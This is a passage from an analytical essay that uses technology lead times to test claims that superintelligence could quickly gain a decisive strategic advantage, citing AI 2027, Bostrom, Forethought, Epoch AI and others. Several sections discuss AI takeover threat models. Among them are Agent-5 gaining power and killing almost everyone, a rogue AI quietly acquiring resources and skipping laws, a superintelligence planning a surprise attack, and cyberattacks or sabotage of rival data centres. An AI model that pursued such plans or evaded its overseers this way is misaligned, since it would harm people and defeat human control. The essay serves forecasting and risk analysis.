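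Figures for code alone can overstate how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Notes* mention a report by Anthropic that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this implies a more than twofold speed-up for individual researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. If researchers had spent half their time coding, and each result still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding could only double their output of code and results. An eightfold rise in code would therefore mean that they were writing more code for each result, and some of it was probably worth little.

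### Laboratories and drug trials

AI has helped laboratories mainly by giving them better things to test. A biologist who has a predicted protein structure can skip months of measurement, but cells and patients still take as long to respond.

Insilico Medicine, a drug company, used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. It found a candidate drug in about 18 months, a step that often takes several years. In 2025 it published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air than at the start, and those on the placebo slightly less.

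That is encouraging, but the groups were too small to settle whether the drug works. Larger trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year, because lung function declines slowly. Moderna's trial also took time, because it had to wait for volunteers to catch Covid-19.

AI could still save a lot of time by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If better choices raised that to one in five, companies would need to test half as many candidates for each success, although each trial would take as long as before. One small trial cannot show whether AI has improved those odds.

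### Building sites and chip factories

Construction is where intelligence seems to have helped least so far, and AI companies face the problem themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long they must wait for more computing power:

| What the company needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| More chips | About 6 months |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
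| A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the wait. If past trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

These times can also be shortened. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. It started with a disused factory, as Pfizer had in Brooklyn in 1943, and had plenty of money. Organization and the existing building saved most of the time, which suggests that AI could save time here only if it made managers and contractors better at their jobs, or replaced them.

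Paperwork looks easier to speed up. American environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and much of that work is writing and reading documents. Suppose a chip factory needs 18 months of planning and permits, then 36 months of construction. If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, the total would fall from 54 months to about 38. Any further saving would have to come from construction or from delivery of the factory's machines, which can take 12 to 18 months.

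Military equipment can take even longer. Generous and colleagues note that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Robots might eventually build such things faster, and AI might design them to be easier to build. Epoch AI considers both possible for data centres and chip factories, but calls them very speculative and expects lead times to keep growing over the next few years.

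## How lead times are used in arguments about superintelligence

Some people expect an AI far more capable than any human to go from a scientific principle to a deployed weapon in months. Whoever controlled it might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, before anyone else could respond. If nobody controlled it, the AI might gain that advantage itself. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) describes the possibility that the first country with self-improving AI would gain a lasting lead in global power.

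*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides this outlook into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. The history of lead times is mainly relevant to the last claim.

### Gaps between rivals

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the leading project's lead over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project will probably finish before its nearest rival begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. Bostrom expected a lead of a few months to a few years, based on a comparison of earlier strategic technologies. He based his case for a fast takeoff,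 and his claims about the weapons that might follow, on arguments about intelligence and not on past lead times.

A shorter lead time does not by itself keep the leader ahead for longer. Suppose two countries each need 24 months to build a weapon, and one starts two months earlier. It will have the weapon to itself for two months. If AI cuts the 24 months to six for both countries, the monopoly still lasts two months.

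The monopoly grows if the leader's AI is also faster. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. Its AI makes research 25 times as fast, while the rival's makes it 10 times as fast. Those figures are for AI research, but suppose they also held for weapons. If a weapon needs 100 months of design at human speed and a factory that takes both sides 12 months to build, then

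leader: 100 ÷ 25 + 12 = 16 months

follower: 2 + 100 ÷ 10 + 12 = 24 months

The leader has eight months alone. Whether that is enough depends on how many weapons it can make and whether it is willing to use them. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for much longer and still did not dominate the Soviet Union.

### Weapons within months

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence with its own goals would defeat humanity by means nobody could foresee. They compare people today with a chess beginner, who can predict losing to a strong computer program without predicting its moves, and with Aztecs who had never seen a gun.

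The comparison with the Spanish conquest is a good warning against assuming that future weapons will resemble known ones, but it is little help in estimating lead times. The Spaniards arrived with guns that Europeans had been improving for about two centuries. They also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox caused a large share of the deaths.

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 exists by the end of 2027. In 2028 it promises the American military new weapons within a few months. It also directs the building of factories in special economic zones, where the government has waived most rules, and by the end of that year these are making a million robots a month. The scenario's historical model is the Second World War, when car factories switched to making tanks and aircraft.

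Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The US government asked Ford to build a bomber factory at Willow Run, near Detroit, and three years later it was producing a bomber an hour. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could manage a similar conversion in one year, though Alexander is sceptical. Ford needed three years even with almost unlimited money and government support, and another company had already designed and flown the bomber.

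*AI 2027* is also less dramatic about weapons than one might expect. The American and Chinese arms build-ups end in a deal rather than a victory. The attack that kills almost everyone comes two and a half years after superintelligence arrives, and the AI gains most of its power because people keep giving it more.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it would take to get from an AI that is vastly better than people at AI research to a superintelligence, which is vastly better than people at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that humans working alone, with no extra computing power, would need 95 years, with an 80 per cent range from 2.4 years to a million. They expect that AI would by then be speeding up the work at least 250-fold, which would cut the 95 years to less than five months.

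### A century in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects both the view that greater intelligence would transform the world instantly and the view that it would add little. He asks how much being smarter helps with each task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Extra intelligence stops helping when a project is waiting for cells to grow, lacks data, or needs people to change a law, just as more pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

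Amodei's evidence includes discoveries that came late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, major biological discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The neglect of penicillin and modified mRNA supports his view, but their later development supports it less, since penicillin still needed years of testing and production work after Oxford took it up.

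*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, tries to put a number on progress in general. It estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over those ten years. In its conservative case, AI research effort matches that of humans and then grows fivefold a year, which over ten years gives

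5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million

Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and this still leaves a thousandfold margin. But that allowance is a guess. If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, as the simplest speed-up formula assumes, even unlimited extra thinking might not be enough.

Forethought also imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The example illustrates how little time governments would have to think, but it would be a poor forecast. Forethought expects less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, and the bomb needed enormous factories.

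It also argues that slow fields need not hold back progress overall, since mathematics and computing could supply most of the century's worth. That holds for an average across fields, but nobody can finish a particular weapon until its slowest necessary step is done. An attacker could, however, choose a weapon that has no slow steps.

Factories might also speed up. Forethought expects robots eventually to build more robots and factories, doubling industrial output every few years or even every few months. The seven technologies provide no test of this idea, because people built all of their factories. *AI 2027* points out that a car factory already makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, though cars cannot build another car factory. If such growth began, a short lead could produce a very large arsenal, which the United States lacked in 1946. Forethought expects a fairly gradual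 start, because people would still have to help build the first capable robots.

### Electricity as the model

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, its use in products, early adoption and the adaptation of institutions. He argues that each stage has its own speed limit. He gives the example of factory owners who at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

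In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to replace it is costly.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to use AI to predict sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies.

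That reply is strong for weapons. Electrification took decades because a whole industry had to change how it worked, whereas a single government could use the atomic bomb with one aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is therefore better evidence about economic growth than about a decisive strategic advantage, which might require only one determined user.

Narayanan has also narrowed his claim. In 2025, he and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. In a later note, he still expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify, but he accepts that fully autonomous self-improvement could change that.

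### Faster minds and more of them

A historical lead time shows that people can do something at least that quickly, not that nobody could do it faster. With better judgement, the Manhattan Project might have developed a good centrifuge and faced different delays. Every past case also depended on human researchers. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique: a pattern in past behaviour can break down when the conditions that produced it change.

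Even people who expect superintelligence to greatly shorten lead times accept that some limits would remain. In the scenario *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of an AI think at about 50 times human speed, doing as much thinking as 15 million people. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because they lack the computing power to run enough experiments.

The amount of experience a learner needs is a less certain limit. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, as an example of how safety slows learning in the real world. AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so a better learner could need far less data. That is a good reason not to assume that future AI must progress as slowly as past AI. But better learning would not have shortened delays such as the time penicillin cultures took to grow.

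### What wartime priority shows

The bomb, Chain Home and penicillin had money and priority that few projects ever get, but people still limited their speed. On the bomb project, Groves could get almost any factory he asked for, but his workers had to sleep, and many of them quit. A race for superintelligence might bring the same priority, and AI's contribution would then come on top of it. One could argue that AI could add little because the wartime projects already went roughly as fast as anyone can, but we can't tell from these cases how much of the remaining time came from human limits.

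The same cases are a worse guide to an AI that acts against its government's wishes. Such an AI could not borrow silver from the Treasury, as the Army did. It would have to buy or steal resources without attracting attention, or persuade people to supply them, as Agent-5 does.

On the other hand, an AI with bad goals could skip delays that responsible developers accept. It might ignore laws and harm to people, which Amodei lists among the limits on a well-behaved AI. Someone making a biological weapon, for instance, would not need a trial like Moderna's, which had 30,000 volunteers.

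### Poor first versions

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that looks for patterns in the history of technology, found that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible. Inventors trying to reach a milestone give up whatever does not help them reach it. To give a First World War bomber enough range to cross the Atlantic, for example, engineers had to sacrifice its ability to carry bombs. AI Impacts also found that improvement often speeds up after the first version, and that experts tend to disagree about basic questions until somebody succeeds. It did not check these patterns rigorously, and many of its examples came from a search for sudden jumps in performance.

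The point-contact transistor and the Me 262 fit the pattern fairly well. If most new weapons do too, rivals would have some time to respond between the first version and a decisive one.

The atomic bomb is the clearest exception. Fissile material was so scarce and expensive that the designers could not learn by building a series of crude bombs, so the first ones had to be useful. The first laser did not have to be useful, because a failed laser cost little.

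The size of the advantage also mattered. Fission releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed a city even though it split less than 2 per cent of its uranium, which was very inefficient by later standards.

A superintelligence planning a surprise attack would have a similar reason to get its weapon right the first time, because a failed attack would warn its enemies. It might simulate the weapon in great detail, but an accurate simulation of a truly new kind of weapon might need data that only tests could provide.

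### Software weapons

A software weapon needs no ore or new factory, and its owner can copy it in seconds because the computers it runs on already exist. Astral Codex Ten predicts that hacking will be one of the first AI skills to matter in world politics, partly because it does not require laboratory supplies. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly argue that an AI company can use a better algorithm almost immediately but has to wait for better chips.

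Attackers also avoid much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because they don't need their targets' permission, whereas an AI tool reaches a hospital only after the hospital agrees to adopt it. Materials and manufacturing, which took up about two thirds of the atomic bomb's lead time, would take almost no time in a cyberattack.

Testing a cyberweapon can still be slow. Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly needed trials on real centrifuges of the same type. It delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Defenders can repair the flaw an attack used once they find it, so a cyberweapon may lose much of its value after its first use.

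Software is therefore the most plausible route to a lead time of days or weeks, but it is less likely to bring lasting dominance. An attacker who shut down a country's networks would still need soldiers or robots to control its territory. Stealing a rival's AI or sabotaging its data centres might be more worrying, because it would give the attacker more time to build something physical.

### Choosing the cases

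A sceptic might object that history can support any conclusion, depending on which technology, period and measure one chooses. Someone who expects sudden change can cite the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which carried messages across the ocean without a ship, while someone who expects slow change can cite the long wait for flying cars. Even the atomic bomb was a huge jump in energy per kilogram but much closer to ordinary progress in explosive power per dollar, because the first bombs cost so much.

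*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not prove AI is the same kind of technology as earlier ones.

Some critics would reason from physics instead of historical comparisons. By the 1920s, measurements of atomic masses showed that nuclear reactions could release enormous energy, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from improvements in explosives. But physics can show that something is possible long before anyone can say when it will happen. Rutherford knew about that energy when he dismissed atomic power as moonshine.

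Without historical comparisons, forecasters have to rely heavily on intuition. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to their forecast saying that it depended substantially on intuitive judgement, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from. Even assuming that AI surpassed the best human coders in March 2027, their 80 per cent range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. An estimate based on the lead times of seven technologies, even badly chosen ones, would be unlikely to have a wider range.

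Comparing individual steps is more useful than comparing whole technologies. Even an otherwise novel weapon probably shares some of the atomic bomb's delays if it needs a new isotope plant, but a weapon that consists only of code does not.

### Working out the route

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes studying specific technologies in this way. It responds to forecasts, such as Cotra's, that superhuman AI could within a year or two produce molecular nanotechnology, which would build things with atomic precision. Epoch AI observes that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult such technologies are to build.

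It suggests defining one technology precisely, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. Damon Binder has done something similar for energy. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that it could double in size within weeks.

Epoch AI also cites older successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked predictions that came true. These examples are also better evidence that engineers can recognize a possible technology than that they can predict when it will arrive, since Tsiolkovsky's equation gave no indication of when a rocket would reach space.

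The MAUD committee's work on the atomic bomb is a closer test because the committee estimated a schedule. The bomb took about twice as long as the committee expected, and would have taken much longer if the Americans had not been willing to spend far more than the committee's estimate.

A study of superintelligence would also be difficult because nobody knows what the AI could do. Epoch AI therefore begins with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If they could build the weapon within a few years, smarter AIs surely could too. If they could not, anyone who still expected smarter AIs to build it that soon would have to say which further ability would make the difference.
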